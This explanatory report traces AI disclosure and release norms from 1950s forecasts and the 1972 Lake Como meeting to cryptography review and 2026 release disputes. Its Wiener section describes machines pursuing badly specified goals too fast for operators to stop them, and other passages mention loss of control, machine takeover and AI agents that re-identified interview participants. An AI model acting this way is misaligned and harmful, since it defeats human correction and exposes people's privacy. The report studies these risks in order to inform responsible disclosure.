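# How AI Researchers Balance Claims of Capability with Discussion of Risk and Responsible Release

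## What disclosure and deployment norms are

Disclosure norms in artificial intelligence (AI) research are shared expectations about what researchers and companies tell others about what a system can do, how they built it, and what could go wrong with it, and about which details they withhold. Deployment norms are expectations about putting a system into use, either inside a company or with outside users. The two overlap because publishing a system in a form that anyone can run also puts it into use. AI researchers took much of this practice from older fields. In 1942, the sociologist Robert K. Merton listed the open sharing of findings among the norms of science, and withholding dangerous details came largely from computer security.

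A model is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the release of advanced models, explains that a model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that they hold what the model has learned. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common score, which lets researchers compare models. In peer review, independent experts assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. A capability claim is a public statement of what a system can do. It often rests on a benchmark score and may or may not have passed peer review.

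### Norms, laws and enforcement

A law has a text, an effective date and an authority that can punish a breach. US policy treats information about nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning it is secret from the moment it exists until officials formally declassify it. The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's AI Act began on August 2, 2026. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a commentary on the international expert report of that name, contrasts those powers with the voluntary frameworks that companies otherwise follow.

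The Encyclopedia.com entry *Norms* gives three features that many definitions share: a rule for or against some behaviour, rewards or punishments that come from other people, and a group whose members recognise the rule and feel entitled to enforce it. The punishment can be as light as an expression of disapproval. On one influential account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people follow a norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think they should. This makes norms hard to change on purpose, because a legislature can amend a law by a vote but can't directly change what people expect of each other.

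In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, asked about such expectations in a survey of 524 researchers who had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. Of these researchers, 84% said authors must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. The survey also found that 59% supported review before publication for work with some chance of doing harm. Only 17% of the people contacted took part, and they gave their own opinions, not their beliefs about what colleagues expected, so the survey is indirect evidence of a norm. Still, the responses suggest that researchers expected openness about ideas much more than about finished models.

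A publication norm is an expectation about what researchers publish, when, in how much detail and with what warnings. Reviewers can enforce one by rejecting a paper, conferences by changing what every submission must contain, employers by insisting on an internal review, and funders by attaching conditions to a grant. Sometimes these norms conflict. Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil-society groups, describes a team that keeps its training data private for safety reasons and then loses its place at a conference that requires public data. In another of its examples, a team discovers a serious risk halfway through a project, but its funder requires open publication.

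Peers can enforce these norms only by criticizing violators or refusing to cooperate with them. Mathematicians tried both in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. More than two dozen Fields Medal winners signed an open letter against the AI industry's conduct in mathematics. Under pressure from scientists, OpenAI helped assemble an independent advisory group, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. The company still released 722 more manuscripts in October. The Association for Human Mathematics, a professional body with a reported 752 members, accused OpenAI of disregarding research norms and urged mathematicians to stop working with it, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*.

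### Two duties called "responsible disclosure"

"Responsible disclosure" can mean either a duty to warn or a duty to withhold. The duty to warn calls for risk disclosure, which means telling others about a system's dangers, failures or incidents. Partnership on AI uses "disclose" in this sense in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), where it asks researchers to state in their papers what motivated the work, what consequences it might have and how much computing power it took. The computing power gives readers an idea of what an attacker would have to spend to train a similar model.

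The duty to withhold means keeping back a model, method or finding because others could misuse it. This is closer to the phrase's original meaning in computer security, where a person who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker first and the public later, often after 90 days. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes how the phrase entered the AI debate in 2019, when OpenAI applied it to the gradual release of its language model GPT-2.

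A hypothetical case shows how the duties can conflict. A company that sells voice-cloning software discovers that a thief could use it to pass several banks' telephone identity checks, with a trick that can be learned in an afternoon. The company announces that it has found "a serious danger to telephone banking" and declines to say more. Customers cannot tell which banks are affected, and engineers elsewhere cannot tell whether the danger is real or the company is advertising how lifelike its voices are. Thieves now know there is a weakness worth looking for. If the company instead describes the trick in full, the banks can start repairing their checks, but thieves can learn the trick and use it the same day.

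Even a bare warning can alert attackers to a possibility they had not considered, a risk that *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) calls an attention hazard. The paper points out that avoiding this hazard can make other dangers worse, because telephone companies and online platforms may not build defences until the public is worried.

In the invented case, the company can tell the banks privately. Often there is no such party to tell. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program can report it to the program's maker, but realistic fake video exploits a weakness in human eyesight, which nobody is responsible for fixing. The researcher could warn people who work on detecting fakes, but would have to decide who really does that work, since, as Partnership on AI observes, anyone can claim to.

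A researcher can come close to meeting both duties when one organisation is clearly responsible. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) reports that AI agents could re-identify participants in interviews run by the AI company Anthropic. The paper gives enough of the method to support the finding but withholds the tools, code and exact procedure. Its author reported the problem to Anthropic's privacy team, and reasoned that publication added little risk because the attack needed no special equipment and capable attackers might already have found it. The decision to publish rested largely on that judgement, which outsiders cannot easily test.

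Another approach is to give different readers different amounts of detail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) records a workshop on estimating AI risks whose participants favoured sharing general insights widely but reserving detailed scenarios for trusted technical bodies. Some also wanted legal protection for those who report, since a company that fears liability has a strong reason to say nothing.

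### What to release, when and to whom

*The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) divides the publication decision into content, timing and distribution. A researcher can choose separately on each, although the debate often sounds like a choice between publishing and not publishing.

Content is what the researcher hands over. The main options help different people:

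- A paper explains the idea, in as much detail as its authors choose. Shevlane and Dafoe expect a strong new insight to help most those skilled groups that could not quite have reached it alone.
- Code saves others the work of rebuilding the method, so it matters more to less skilled users. Its form matters as well: a program that trains a model on a single processor is less useful to an attacker than one that runs easily on hundreds.
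- Weights spare the recipient the cost of training. A model has open weights when its developer publishes them so that anyone can run and modify it.
- A demonstration or online service lets people use the system without holding any of its parts, and can require no skill at all. Researchers could make convincing synthetic faces for over a year before websites offered them to anyone at a click.

A developer can release work at once, on a date announced in advance, or after some outside event, such as another group's publication of the same technique. The developer can also set dates on which to reconsider the decision. Staged release means publishing successively larger or more capable versions, with time between them to watch for harm. Researchers who delay publication can lose credit for a discovery, so Partnership on AI suggests publishing a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short string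 of characters computed from the text. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, but researchers can use it later to prove that the paper existed on that date.

Distribution is about who receives a system or result. A developer can offer a system to everyone or restrict access to selected or vetted users. Publicity also affects distribution, because a press campaign brings a result to people who would not otherwise have read the paper, including attackers. Researchers do not run press campaigns for every result, as Whittlestone and Ovadya note, and few publish a complete working system with all its data. They were choosing what to release, often for practical or commercial reasons, well before anyone cited safety as a justification.

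Most of these choices can be reversed. The operator of an online service can limit how often people use it or shut it down, but a developer has no such control over open weights that others have downloaded. A developer can open a closed model later but cannot recall downloaded weights, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight releases. Refusing to release a model does not remove every danger, since the company's own staff may still use it. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*, an account of November 2026 reporting by Axios, relays Anthropic's view that keeping a model internal does not automatically make it safe.

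### The trade-off between openness and withholding

Openness lets other people check a claim. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution as both a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Because both were public, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge could show in October 2026 that they did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem and the paper contains something different.

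Later that month OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework beneath much of modern physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. This time it kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists examined it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced the proof was correct before releasing it. In the meantime, no one else could check the capability claim. Mathematicians quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* complained that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely. Scientists who study language models face a related difficulty. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that closed models limit what outsiders can reliably conclude, and that the extra information companies supply does not generally solve the problem.

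Openness can also help defenders, though how much depends on whether a defence exists. Software makers can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the fix to every user automatically. Many misuses of AI, meaning deliberate harmful uses of a published result or released system, have no such fix. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice by phone. The criminals exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which no one can patch. Software that detects artificial voices might have to listen in on calls and would sometimes flag real voices.

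Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude from such cases that a significant fraction of AI publications would do security more harm than good. Their argument is theoretical, with no count of cases, and it leaves out every benefit of publication other than security. They also reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They argue that a researcher should ask which decision would be best if the whole field adopted it.

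Withholding a technology may slow misuse and give defenders time to prepare. It also leaves control with a few wealthy groups and lets a company present the protection of a commercial secret as social responsibility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that opening the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, while keeping others closed might concentrate power or hold back science. It also puts the best open models only several months behind the best closed ones. For many capabilities, then, a single company's restraint delays wider access by only months, and that delay is valuable mainly if somebody uses it to build defences.

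Whittlestone and Ovadya trace much of the disagreement to differing beliefs about facts. People disagree about whether misuse or concentrated power is the larger risk, whether withholding works when rivals are close behind, and how soon much more dangerous systems will arrive. Someone who expects such systems soon has reason to practise caution early, even with models that do not need it.

### Talk of capability and talk of risk

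Safety claims are harder to support than capability claims, because one success is enough to show that a system can do something, while a safety claim has to cover failures that nobody has seen yet. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, remarks that if a system scores 99.9% on a benchmark, a safety researcher learns more from the 0.1% of cases that failed than from the score. Navaie also examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave acceptably by human standards. Nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent check of its central claim. This is a very small sample, read by one person, but it suggests that researchers can write about risk at length without anyone verifying what they say.

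At the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, its chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said the gap between the pace of the technology and the ability to build effective safeguards "remains a critical challenge", according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. A related question throughout the history of these norms, from the 1950s onward, is whether researchers' discussion of risks kept pace with their growing claims about what their machines could do.

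## Predictions and warnings in early AI research, 1950s to 1970s

Artificial intelligence took its name from a workshop that the computer scientist John McCarthy organised at Dartmouth College in 1956. Within a few years, leading researchers were predicting dates by which machines would match people. In 1960 a prominent mathematician warned in the journal *Science* that such machines could do great damage while following their instructions. In 1972 a group of mostly AI researchers spent five days in Italy discussing the dangers of their own work.

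### Forecasts of intelligent machines

The AI pioneer Herbert Simon said in a 1957 talk that machines could already think, learn and create. He gave a computer ten years to become world chess champion and to write music that critics would value. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, places the peak of the optimism between 1956 and 1973. Several leading figures gave a date or a rough deadline:

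| Forecast or goal | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | A computer first beat a reigning champion in a match in 1997 |
| Marvin Minsky, 1961: machines may surpass people in general intelligence | "Within our lifetime" | Minsky died in 2016, before any machine had done so |
| I. J. Good, 1962: a machine that designs better machines will set off an explosion in science | 1978 | By 1970 Good expected such a machine around 1994, give or take ten years |
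| McCarthy, 1963: build a fully intelligent machine | About 1973 | In 1977 McCarthy put the wait at 5 to 500 years |
| Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Within a generation | During the 1970s researchers turned from general problem-solving to narrow expert programs |

The McCarthy goal is weaker evidence than the others because it comes from a book that the roboticist Hans Moravec published in 1988. Simon set no date for his boldest prediction. He expected machines to handle, in a "visible future", the whole range of problems that people had applied their minds to. About twenty-five years later, a reviewer in The New York Review of Books attributed this standard to Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell and called the ambition as absurd as ever.

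More limited forecasts were more accurate. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that friends who worked on chess programs expected master-level play in 10 to 25 years. A later annotation to the article puts the actual wait at roughly 23 years. Researchers also disagreed about when machines would reach adult human intelligence. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected this within 20 years, while 42% thought it would take more than 50.

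Later accounts have also made some early forecasts sound bolder than they were. Writers often quote Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Muehlhauser points out that in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as promising a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained plain errors, including the wrong first name for Alan Turing.

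The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused Simon in 1965 of hiding how badly the chess work was going. Seymour Papert (1968) replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that Simon and his co-authors had openly described the "mediocre" play of chess programs in 1963. Papert, a colleague of Minsky's at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was defending his own field, but he still recorded a case in which a capability claim had grown without anyone lying.

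At Dartmouth in 1956, Minsky proposed some rules for proving theorems in geometry and tried them by hand, before anyone had written a program to use them. They led to a neat proof that if sides AB and AC of a triangle ABC are equal, angles B and C are equal too. The proof compares the triangle with its mirror image, ACB. Side AB matches AC, AC matches AB, and the angle between them is the same, so the triangles are identical and angle B equals angle C. As the story spread, "Minsky's rules suggested a proof" became "a program generated a new proof", and then "a computer invented an elegant new proof". The cybernetics researcher Ross Ashby credited the proof to a real program by Herbert Gelernter and wrote that it settled for good whether machines could produce something new. Gelernter's papers did not mention the proof, and it was not entirely new.

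### Wiener's argument about speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener was an MIT mathematician and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1949 he drafted an essay for *The New York Times* predicting that machines would do what people asked for rather than what they should have asked for. The newspaper never ran it, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. Wiener gave a fuller version of the argument in a December 1959 lecture, which *Science* published in May 1960.

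Wiener began by rejecting the common belief that a machine can only give back what its maker put in, and so must stay under the maker's control. His example was a checkers program developed at IBM. The simplest programs of this kind gave a numerical weight to features of the board, such as pieces lost or freedom of movement, and chose the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviewed past games and changed the weights to fit the games that had ended in victory. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the features but could no longer predict the strategy.

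Wiener also warned that a machine's speed can keep people from controlling it. People control a process by noticing that it's going wrong and correcting it, but an operator who can switch off a fast machine may not know until too late that it is time to do so. Wiener compared this operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand because the muscles work but send back no information about where the limbs are.

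Wiener then considered the goal a machine is given. If the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output, it may bankrupt the owner by filling the warehouses with bottles that nobody will buy. His more serious example was a machine that learns from war games when to launch a nuclear attack. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a policy that wins under those rules but destroys the nation.

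The danger comes from giving a badly stated goal to a fast machine. In a slow machine, such a goal may do little harm, because someone notices a problem, such as bottles piling up, and stops the line. If the machine finishes before anyone can react, the instruction has to be right the first time. Wiener wrote that people had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He added that scientists work on a process whose results may appear long after their careers end, and that they had no right to assume that using new powers faster was always better.

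Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by the programmer's rules. Freethink reproduces a 1960 newspaper headline reporting that IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over.

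Samuel's reply is a good answer to the fear that machines will develop wishes of their own. It is a much weaker answer to the example of the bottle factory, which has no will and goes wrong because it carries out its owner's instruction. In 1981 Samuel still described Wiener's concern as an "almost paranoid obsession" and complained that people who shared it were blaming computers for human failings. But Wiener had also blamed people, telling an interviewer in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* that the danger was essentially intellectual laziness.

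### The Lake Como meeting of 1972

Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, used archives in New York and London to show that leading AI researchers of the 1970s raised questions about social harm themselves. Histories of the field have often described researchers of that period as dismissing such questions, with Joseph Weizenbaum as the only dissenter. The British AI researcher Donald Michie spent almost two years arranging a conference on the subject, with money from the Rockefeller Foundation. It took place from 11 to 15 June 1972 at Villa Serbelloni, on Lake Como in Italy.

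The ten official participants were all men, and nine of them worked in machine intelligence or related industries. Michie, the organiser, came from Edinburgh, Cordell Green and McCarthy from Stanford, Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London, and John Alan Robinson from Syracuse University. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked for Xerox, Peter Will for IBM and Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi Electric. The tenth was Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland, whom Michie invited as a "lay assessor". Michie's wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, also attended, but the villa's director classed her with the other wives as a "non-conferee". The director thought the group badly needed anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

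Michie first called the conference "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", but by the time it met, the title was "The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research". The change shifted attention away from what researchers owed others and toward what might happen. Michie had used a 1971 paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory, who did not attend, to justify the event to the foundation. Gregory used the example of a machine judge to argue that some effects of AI were moral questions that measuring outcomes could not settle. The meeting, however, relied heavily on forecasting. In a questionnaire given on both the first and last days, Michie asked participants how many years away human-level machines were and whether there was a significant risk of an eventual takeover.

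Green's outline of the discussion lists specific dangers:

- People could lose freedom as they hand decisions to machines, or lose control of systems too complex to understand.
- Automatic systems that run cities could disregard human values.
- "Political megalomaniacs" could use machine intelligence, and democracies could become tyrannical with better tools for surveillance, persuasion and coercion.
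- Countries could enter "cut-throat competition" to develop the technology.

The participants accepted that researchers should identify such risks, and they discussed some remedies. Bobrow suggested that governments control large collections of data, and Green's outline mentions monitoring who has access to them. To address the loss of control, the group proposed more research, on programs that could understand other programs. But the participants mostly refused to consider whether the dangers were a reason to limit their own work. They all signed a statement saying that important social consequences of computing and automation were already visible, and that machine intelligence needed more time to develop. The statement did not promise any further work on the subject.

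Powell argues that it was disingenuous to claim that 1972 was too early to speculate, since the participants had just spent days speculating. In the speech he prepared for the meeting, McCarthy confidently forecast that AI would let people understand the consequences of different policies much better than they did then. On that view, the best way to deal with the risks was to build the technology and consult it. The speech is better evidence of his reasons than the phrase "too early to speculate", which Powell takes from a book by Margaret Boden that wrongly says McCarthy refused to attend.

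In April 1971, Michie described the conference entirely in terms of threats, including unemployment, military dangers and damage to people's image of themselves. By June 1972, he was worried about money because he knew that a government-backed review was about to recommend moving funds away from research like his. By then, the conference also had a list of benefits, such as computer aids for artists, that was about as long as its list of dangers. The timing suggests a connection, though Powell says only that the review might have influenced him.

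A more charitable explanation accounts for only part of the group's delay. Many researchers in 1972 believed that human-level machines were more than fifty years away, and anyone who sincerely believed this could reasonably leave the problem of a machine takeover to later generations. But the group also put off action on surveillance and political abuse of databases, which required only better versions of computers that governments and companies already had.

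### The Lighthill report and the price of unmet promises

James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, wrote the review that worried Michie. He submitted it in 1972, and Britain's Science Research Council published it the next year as *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*. Lighthill found that the field had achieved far less than its researchers had promised. A central reason was that methods that worked on small, simplified problems failed on realistic ones, where the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. He wanted money to go to industrial and biomedical applications instead of "building robots", and he criticised Michie's work in particular.

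Based on the report, the British government decided to end support for AI research at all but two universities. The United States had made a similar cut earlier. In 1966, an advisory committee found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none would soon, and the government then cancelled its funding for machine translation. Historians disagree about how deep the wider slump was. Some date the first "AI winter", a period of reduced funding and interest, to about 1973, although the term first appeared at a 1984 debate, according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*. The AI researcher Nils Nilsson, whom Muehlhauser cites, instead considers about 1975 to 1985 a boom.

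Still, researchers had learned that they could lose funding by overpromising. Histories of the field describe older researchers becoming more careful about forecasts during the 1970s and warning younger colleagues against exaggeration. Lighthill had complained about poor results, so his criticism gave them no similar reason to say more about possible harm. If anything, researchers at risk of losing a grant had a reason to talk about benefits, as Michie's changing plans suggest.

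### Weizenbaum and the tasks computers should not do

In the 1960s, Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's remarks back into questions. He was dismayed that users confided in it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that only people should do some tasks, even if computers could do them. *A Computer and Its Man*, RAND's review of the book, explains that he also thought some research should not be done at all.

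Weizenbaum criticized what he called the "imperialism of instrumental reason", the habit of treating every question as a technical one, but he did not claim that AI was impossible. According to a University of St Andrews summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, one of his examples was of scientists who wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam. They did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they proposed a technical alternative, the widespread use of landmines.

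This argument gives little reason for the kind of delay that the Lake Como group favoured. Better machines would not meet the objection that a person ought to answer for sending another person to prison, so the question can be settled before anyone builds a machine judge. Waiting to test better machines would make sense if the objection were that a machine's verdicts are unreliable. Michie had included in the conference readings a 1972 paper by Weizenbaum that criticised the typical essay on computers for relying on computer scientists to protect the public.

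McCarthy reviewed Weizenbaum's book in 1976 and firmly rejected it. He complained that Weizenbaum's position was hard to determine because he made extreme statements and later contradicted them. McCarthy thought the book used computing to support the view, already promoted by writers such as Lewis Mumford, that the scientific picture of the world was morally wrong. He listed as one of its main claims that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum called this a misreading and said his main point was that no single way of seeing the world, whether scientific, religious or political, was enough. He also objected to McCarthy's suggestion that a struggle over academic appointments at MIT lay behind the book.

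McCarthy hoped that AI would help people foresee the results of their choices, so he thought a ban on some kinds of research would make later decisions worse. Weizenbaum thought that some choices did not depend on foreseeing results. Their exchange only partly addressed this disagreement, because much of it concerned the tone and consistency of Weizenbaum's book.

Some other colleagues were less hostile. Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, praised McCarthy's review but found that the book's harsh accusations against AI researchers obscured important concerns. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought that even readers who did not find the book alarming could use it to sharpen their moral judgement. Michie, however, called Weizenbaum's argument "demagogy", despite his own interest in the subject.

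### McDermott and the names of programs

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1976) criticized a less obvious kind of overclaiming. He objected to "wishful mnemonics", names for parts of a program that describe what the programmer hopes they will do. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the research is supposed to show. McDermott warned that such names could mislead many people, above all the researcher.

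Suppose a programmer writes a routine that reads "Sue gave Tom a book" and records Sue as the giver, Tom as the receiver, and the book as the object. If the routine is called UNDERSTAND, the programmer will report in print that UNDERSTAND processed the sentence correctly, and readers will easily conclude that the program understood it. McDermott proposed the label G0034 instead. The computer would carry out exactly the same steps, but readers would have to ask what G0034 does. To show that the program understands anything, the programmer would need evidence, perhaps that it can answer questions such as "Who has the book now?" about sentences it has not processed before.

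McDermott applied the same test to stored knowledge. Many programs of the time recorded facts as links between labelled points, such as "happiness is a state of mind". Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You* recounts his suggestion that the programmer replace STATE-OF-MIND with G1073, the kind of arbitrary symbol a computer generates. The program works exactly as before, but "happiness is a G1073" looks far less impressive. All the apparent knowledge about minds came from the English words, which only the reader understood.

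Programmers need names that remind them what each part of a program is for, and neutral labels don't do this. McDermott recommended trying neutral labels in key places, to check whether the programmer still admired the system. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, Ireson-Paine describes another of McDermott's targets, the researcher who finds the faults in a first version of a program and then acts as if the improved version already exists. This discourages others from doing the work, because the problem appears to be solved. McDermott admitted to making these mistakes himself, and wrote that most AI workers were responsible people.

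The naming habit he joked about continued. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes IBM's statement that its Watson system "understands context and nuance in seven languages". She found the same problem in benchmarks, which researchers name after the skills they hope to test. A high score on a test called "reading comprehension" shows only that a system did well on those questions, not that it has a general ability to understand what it reads.

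### After the warnings

Michie kept trying to continue the discussion after Lake Como. He asked for £4,000 for a two-year study by the same group, although Balfour had told him that the other members showed little enthusiasm. He tried to hold another conference on the Greek island of Spetses in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. As his colleagues lost interest, he looked elsewhere for support, inviting a historian and the Labour politician Shirley Williams. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977.

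The Lake Como statement and the dispute over Weizenbaum's book changed little in everyday research. Authors had no new duty to discuss harm in their papers, and conferences had no new rule to enforce. Funders had at least reacted when researchers overstated what their programs could do. Some time between 1973 and 1984, Michie also proposed an undergraduate course at Edinburgh that would cover the social side of AI. Powell found that the only preliminary reading Michie recommended was a set of forecasts from an AI conference, which reported a "strong mood of optimism".

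## How cryptography and computer security set rules for disclosure, 1975 to 2014

In 1976, two Stanford researchers published a method of secret communication that American intelligence officials thought should be classified. After several years of dispute, academic cryptographers agreed to a voluntary system of government review before publication. A separate dispute over software flaws produced a 90-day deadline for repairing them. AI researchers later borrowed from both the review system and the deadline.

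### The 1977 letter

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects those of the US government. Until the 1970s, it and the armed forces kept most advanced cryptography to themselves. Ordinary codes required the two sides to share a secret key before they could exchange messages. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford proposed a way to avoid this in 1976, and Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT made it workable the next year.

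In the MIT method, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use it to encode a message, but decoding the message requires the two primes. A computer could quickly find and multiply two fifty-digit primes. As the mathematician Susan Landau explained in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, recovering them from the product was essentially impossible with the methods of the time. MIT received 7,000 requests for the paper.

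In July 1977, a letter signed "J. A. Meyer" reached the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a conference at Cornell University. US arms regulations required a licence to export code-making equipment or technical information about it. Meyer warned that publishing cryptography papers or presenting them at the conference might break these rules. The penalty was a fine of up to $100,000, two years in prison, or both. Reporters from *Science* soon discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA. The agency's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that it had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted alone.

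Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that publication was legal, but that the export law could be read another way. The lawyer added that the university would defend Hellman in court but could not go to jail for him, according to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine. Students would be harder to defend, so Hellman presented Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig's work at Cornell that October while they stood on the stage. At MIT, Rivest stopped mailing copies of the paper for a time on legal advice, but the government prosecuted nobody.

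The following spring, the Patent Office formally ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, not to reveal the principles of an encryption device he had invented. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, notes that the order gave no justification, no end date and no indication of how to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted both orders before the end of 1978. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded in a nonbinding memorandum that the arms regulations were unconstitutional when they stopped private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas.

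### The reasons on each side

The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it couldn't break, or learn that it was already breaking their existing ones. If a professor published a general way to break a type of code, an embassy whose code the agency was reading could switch to another, and the agency would lose a source even though nobody had leaked a secret. The NSA also worried about American codes. Some US equipment dated from soon after the Second World War, and the agency was designing new equipment to last until 2030, so a published discovery could do damage for decades.

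Hellman argued that the world had changed since the war. Businesses were moving money and records by computer, and without good codes they were exposed to theft and surveillance. He had tried to avoid subjects that troubled the NSA, but its staff would not tell him which ones they were. This was a basic problem for any voluntary restraint, because a list of forbidden topics would have shown foreign governments where to look.

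Inman was puzzled at first because he thought drug dealers were almost the only buyers of encryption outside government. He visited researchers in California and learned about the commercial problem they were trying to solve. Wallerstein also saw merit in their argument that too much secrecy about encryption could itself harm national security if foreign agents could disrupt the economy by altering computer records.

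The researchers had reason to doubt the NSA's word. In a 1979 speech, Inman said it was "totally false" that the agency had weakened the Data Encryption Standard, a government-approved code that banks used. Documents declassified decades later show that the agency had pressed IBM, the code's designer, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and that the two compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so trying every 64-bit key would take 256 times as many attempts as trying every 56-bit key. Some of the agency's other changes appear to have made the code stronger, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

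### Voluntary review before publication

Inman first tried to get a law passed that would restrict cryptographic research, but the proposal had little chance in a Congress that wanted fewer controls on trade. In 1980, at the NSA's request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges, set up a group of nine to find a compromise. It included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer.

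The group considered compulsory review and rejected it. Its members had no security clearances, and they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the NSA really needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. In January 1981, they approved a two-year trial that worked as follows:

1. An author sent a paper to the NSA at the same time as to a journal.
2. The NSA promptly returned it with any request for changes, cuts or delay, and explained the request as far as it could.
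3. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
4. The author and the journal could still publish whatever they liked.

Only Davida dissented. He thought it was too hard to separate basic research from knowledge useful in real codes, and he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one. He thought the NSA should protect the country by staying ahead of everyone else. The NSA was also dissatisfied. Journals received papers at the same time as the agency did, so it feared that a "blockbuster" discovery might be published before anyone could stop it.

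By 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It thought two of them affected national security, and it settled both cases with the authors. Landau, writing at about the same time, counted 35 papers, with "minor changes" in two. The whole field consisted of a few dozen researchers who published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 submissions suggest that a good share of them took part. This is evidence against Pierce's judgment in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (1984) that the scheme had failed. Pierce quoted a 1982 book that said researchers had "all but officially ignored" it.

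The two-year trial of NSA review was still running in 1994, according to a report by the computing society ACM (1994). The report found that the NSA had made few requests, that some authors had agreed not to publish, and that the review had not discouraged research in the long run. The National Research Council repeated this conclusion two years later but cited the ACM report for it, so its finding is not independent. Neither report could count the projects that researchers never began. In 1989, Davida was still complaining that the NSA had "bullied" academics.

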